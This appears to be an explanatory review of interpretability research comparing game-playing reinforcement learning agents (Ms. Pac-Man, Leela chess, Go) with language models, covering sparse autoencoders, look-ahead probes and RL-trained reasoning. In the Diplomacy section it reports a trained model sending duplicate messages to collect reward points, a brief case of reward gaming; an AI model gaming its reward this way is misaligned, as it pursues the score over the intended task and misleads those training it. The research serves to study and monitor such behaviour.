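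CoinRun's levels vary in layout but little else, and the readable features represented objects in the layout. Features in earlier layers mostly seemed to be memorised patterns of colour, and those in later layers were mixtures that the team couldn't decipher. Text varies in spelling, grammar, subject, style and argument. If the hypothesis is right, a language model should have readable features at many of these levels of abstraction, and in that respect it could be easier to interpret than an agent that has seen only one game. DuPlessie cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoder features became more interpretable as language models grew. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in ways other than the data they can learn from.

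The hypothesis is less encouraging about reinforcement learning. Training a language model on a narrow set of tasks may add features that are hard to interpret, even if the model's older features are easy to interpret. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on 100, 1,000 or 100,000 different problems, then asking judges to label the features that changed most, without telling them which copy each feature came from.

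Network depth may also affect how well the methods work. The CoinRun team thought their most helpful design choice was to use 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which concentrated the features for objects in one layer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of the key-collecting agent in Heist, used the same design for the same reason. The agent still mastered the game. Researchers studying a commercial language model can't choose how many layers it has.

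### Dead features in Ms. Pac-Man

Sparse autoencoders became popular for language models and then moved to game-playing agents, the opposite of the direction people usually mean by transfer. DuPlessie, a student in MIT's PRIMES research programme, applied them to 24 networks trained by reinforcement learning to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Each network had fewer than 880,000 parameters, and their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. DuPlessie trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on a layer of 512 neurons in each network, allowing 50 features to be active at once.

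Some features were easy to interpret. One was most active when the player was leaving the bottom-right corner after collecting a power-up, and it made moves back down or to the right less likely. The feature is tied to a place in a particular maze, as the diversity hypothesis would predict for an agent that keeps seeing the same few mazes.

Between 70% and 85% of the autoencoders' features never activated in 2,500 games. DuPlessie reports that in language models, dead and almost-dead features together make up 10% to 50% of the total. Seventeen of the 24 autoencoders had fewer live features than the layer had neurons, although a large dictionary is meant to find more features than neurons.

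Dead features are normally considered a fault, and DuPlessie (2025), in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, says that having fewer of them implies a better underlying language model. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the best-playing networks had 400 to 550 live features, and networks with more or fewer tended to score worse. DuPlessie suggests that this may be roughly the number of features the game requires. The relationship is fairly loose, as the fitted curve explains only a third of the variation in scores.

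The autoencoder's settings may be partly responsible, because 50 active features at a time may be too many for a game this simple. If 50 features are active at a time and only 400 are alive, each live feature is active on 12.5% of frames on average (50 ÷ 400). DuPlessie considers features active on more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

One feature also had two meanings. In some situations it made the player more likely to go up and right towards a power-up, and in others it stopped the player from turning away from an edible ghost. This can't be because the dictionary was too small to give each meaning its own feature, since well over a thousand features were unused. Researchers who found a feature like this in a language model might conclude that the dictionary was too small.

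*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts the method to game-playing agents by training the features to predict the agent's preferences among its actions as well as to reconstruct its activations. This should discourage the autoencoder from using features for information the agent ignores. The researchers then compare the features with known concepts, such as the shape the agent selected. However, a feature may match an action because it was trained to, even if the agent's network doesn't divide up its decisions that way.

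DuPlessie offers other possible explanations for the dead features, including a strong bias against superposition that limits the number of features to 512, the number of neurons in the layer. Training the same agent with layers of 256, 512 and 2,048 neurons would help to decide between them. If the number of live features stayed near 400 in the wider layers, the limit would come from the game. If it rose with the width, size alone would change what the dictionary finds, and we could infer little about a larger agent from the features counted in a small one.

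## What do systems between the two kinds show?

Language models differ from the Sokoban agent in much more than size. If a method works on one and fails on the other, the cause could be the architecture, the pretraining, the training signal or the written reasoning. Ideally, researchers would change one of these at a time, for example by training two copies of a transformer on the same Sokoban levels, one from random weights and one from pretrained weights. The systems in this table come from separate projects, so they also differ in other ways, but each one in the middle rows shares some properties with the agent at the top and some with the language model at the bottom:

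| System | Initial weights | Network | Training signal for the task | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Random | Recurrent, convolutional | Reward | None |
| Leela, a chess network | Random | Transformer, one token per square | Results of a search by earlier networks | None |
| First Go network | Random | Convolutional | Moves in recorded games | None |
| Second Go network | Random | Convolutional | Reward from self-play | None |
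| Diplomacy model | Pretrained on text | Transformer | Reward | Yes |
| Chess language model | Pretrained on text | Transformer | Examples, then reward | Partly replaced by four silent steps |
| Typical RL-trained language model | Pretrained on text | Transformer | Reward, usually after examples | Often |

Othello-GPT and the Decision Transformer also fall between the two kinds of system, because they are transformers that learned games by imitation. GPT-OSS-20B does too when it navigates a grid presented as text.

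### Look-ahead in one pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, and chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

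"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela, a chess network, uses information about the third move when it chooses the first. Both players' moves are counted, so the third move is the player's second. The test uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't, each with one winning line. The researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the right first move, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.

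At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, reduced them by only 0.55 on average. One attention head seems to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting just one of that head's 4,096 attention weights to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. A probe also predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

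The mechanism depends on the type of position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by such patterns and found that the head matters most when the reply lands on that square. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replies elsewhere, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz also found weak traces of the seventh move, the player's fourth.

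Cruz then took 609 positions in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is better evidence that a network compares consequences than anything in the rhyming experiments. Cruz acknowledges that the results could reflect sophisticated pattern matching rather than true planning.

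Like the Sokoban agent, Leela has no language. The main difference is that Leela is a transformer. Its look-ahead shows that a network can represent several future moves without recurrence, and that being transformers isn't enough to explain why language models' plans are short. But Leela's squares can all attend to one another, so information can pass from a later move's square to an earlier one's, whereas tokens in a language model can't attend to later tokens. Leela's training also differs from the Sokoban agent's. Jenner and colleagues note that this version of Leela learned by supervised learning from searches run by an earlier network. The moves it copied already reflected look-ahead, so Leela doesn't show that reward alone would teach a transformer to look ahead.

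### The right move, overruled

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The look-ahead seemed to work normally. Patching the third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

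The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Measures of chess concepts such as king safety showed that its late layers increasingly favour safe moves. Sandmann and colleagues therefore steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same kind of steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

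This is weaker evidence of an override than it looks, because puzzles often reward sacrifices, and steering towards riskier play could help even where the network had found no solution. In the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no known solution to recover. The look-ahead tests are better evidence because they don't depend on steering.

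Language models, like game-playing networks, seem able to compute a good answer and still not use it. Sandmann and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's middle layers contained a correct answer, but its late layers replaced it when the prompt included false examples. In Leela, the habit that overrode the network's calculations came from chess, so a network can have such habits without pretraining on text.

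Sandmann and colleagues also argue that such a habit may be harder to correct in a reasoning model. When they ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. A language model gets no such correction if the habit keeps the right answer out of all its attempts. They inferred this from how the training works and did not test it on a language model.

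### Does it matter whether the network learned from reward?

Go allows a more direct comparison between learning from reward and learning by imitation. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, compared a network that learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games with ELF OpenGo, which learned by reinforcement learning. They collected about 10,000 games with comments by human reviewers and trained linear probes to predict from each network's activations whether a comment contained a given Go term.

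Both networks encoded many of the same terms. For "atari", a threat to capture stones, the probe's AUC was 0.69 in the imitation network and 0.73 in the reinforcement learning network. For "pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, it was 0.91 in both. Across all the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. In both networks, simple patterns such as walls were easiest to read from early layers, and the reviewers' terms were easiest to read from later ones.

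Reward therefore isn't necessary for a network to represent these concepts. If the same is true of language models, finding a concept in one says little about whether it came from reward or from text. But the correlation may be high partly because some words are easier than others to predict from any network. "Fuseki" means the opening of the game, which a probe can recognise from an almost empty board, while "up" has many meanings and is hard to predict. The probes also tested only for terms that people use, so they couldn't find a concept that only the reinforcement learning network had learned.

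The comparison only roughly isolates the training signal because the two networks also differed in architecture, playing strength and input. One received recent moves, while the other received the number of free points next to each group of stones. Tomlin and colleagues did not test whether either network uses these concepts to choose a move. Two networks could represent the same walls and threats but differ in how far ahead they plan or what goals they pursue.

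### A language model that plays Napoleon

The Diplomacy model, by contrast, keeps the pretraining and written reasoning of a language model but learns a game from reward. In Full-Press Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and negotiate in free text between moves. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes two training runs of Qwen3-235B, each with 25 steps of GRPO. The model earned a point for every supply centre it gained and 0.02 points for most messages it sent.

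In the successful run, the model increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area", switched into foreign languages and wrote like Napoleon, with royal titles. Napoleon was not part of the reward, so the character must have come from pretraining. The model also began to send duplicate messages, which earned points. This habit apparently spread to its diary, where it wrote duplicate entries even though they earned no points.

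The researchers found these changes by applying sparse autoencoders to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, rather than to the model they had trained. They gave Gemma the trained model's transcripts and recorded which of 262,000 features became active as it processed them. Another language model then grouped related features into hypotheses about how the behaviour had changed. Because the method uses only what the trained model wrote, it can't show whether reinforcement learning built anything new inside that model.

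It can still be useful for monitoring. A feature linked to correctly ending a phase of the game separated the successful run from the failed one at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. Three experts rated 85% of the grouped hypotheses as helpful. In a second study, 32 people judged which of two short excerpts came from later in training. Without a hint, they were right about 48% of the time. When hypotheses were given as hints, seven of the 12 from the autoencoder improved accuracy and five reduced it. Five of the six from language-model summaries also reduced it. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses on average, so the individual results are unreliable, but the explanations experts liked didn't always help people recognise the behaviour.

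The untrained agent scored 14.2% higher when the researchers added ten descriptions of learned behaviours to its system prompt. They report a p-value of 0.006, which is consistent with 20 games per condition, but they describe only 10. With 10 games, the p-value would be about 0.06 if the reported spreads are standard deviations. Even if the improvement is real, it shows that the descriptions contain useful advice, not that the trained model had internal features corresponding to them.

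### Chess with four silent steps

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, did examine the trained model's internals. He taught Qwen3-14B to explain chess positions in five written sections and then choose a move. He then replaced the first two sections with four silent steps, in which the model takes its last hidden vector as its next input without first turning it into a word. This vector is a little like the hidden state that the Sokoban agent carries from one tick to the next. Finally, he applied 150 steps of GRPO with a reward that depended first on making a legal move.

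The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none. The model still chose the best move about 10% of the time. With only 100 positions, the gain in legal moves could partly be chance, but the drop in false checkmate claims is too large to be explained by chance.

To test whether the model used its silent steps, Kshirsagar replaced their contents before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of legal moves in each case (the trained model's normal score is 58% here because of small numerical differences between runs):

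| Contents of the four silent steps | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of similar size | 48% | 60% |
| Steps removed | 44% | 57% |
| Steps replaced with padding | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The vectors' contents hardly mattered before or after reinforcement learning. At both stages, the vectors were almost the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, plays much worse when researchers erase what its path channels carry from one step to the next.

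Both columns come from the same model, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning stage better than the others do. It is weaker evidence about silent reasoning in general, because the model still wrote the other three sections of its explanation before it moved and could do any necessary reasoning there. Also, unlike in the Sokoban agent, the training signal reached only the written words, so the reward could not directly improve the silent vectors. Kshirsagar tried a version that sent an approximate signal into the silent steps, but legal moves rose only from 44% to 50%. He notes that the approximation may have limited the gain.

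Since the silent steps didn't explain the improvement, Kshirsagar looked at how reinforcement learning had changed the weights. For each weight matrix, he split the change into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_i$ and calculated its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the change:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

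The effective rank is 1 if the whole change lies along one direction. The average effective rank was 2.5 out of a possible 32. Measured by squared size, 86.2% of the change was in the layers' feed-forward parts rather than in attention.

A change this concentrated suggests that reinforcement learning made a few adjustments to an existing network instead of building a planner. But Kshirsagar trained only a small add-on to the weights, which limited the change to 32 directions, while the matrices themselves allow thousands. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes matrices along almost all their directions. Both results could hold in the same model, because a change can include every direction and still be strong in only a few. Kshirsagar's result also comes from one short training run that taught the model to follow the rules more often but not to play better chess.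 Training that made the model look several moves ahead might change the weights quite differently.
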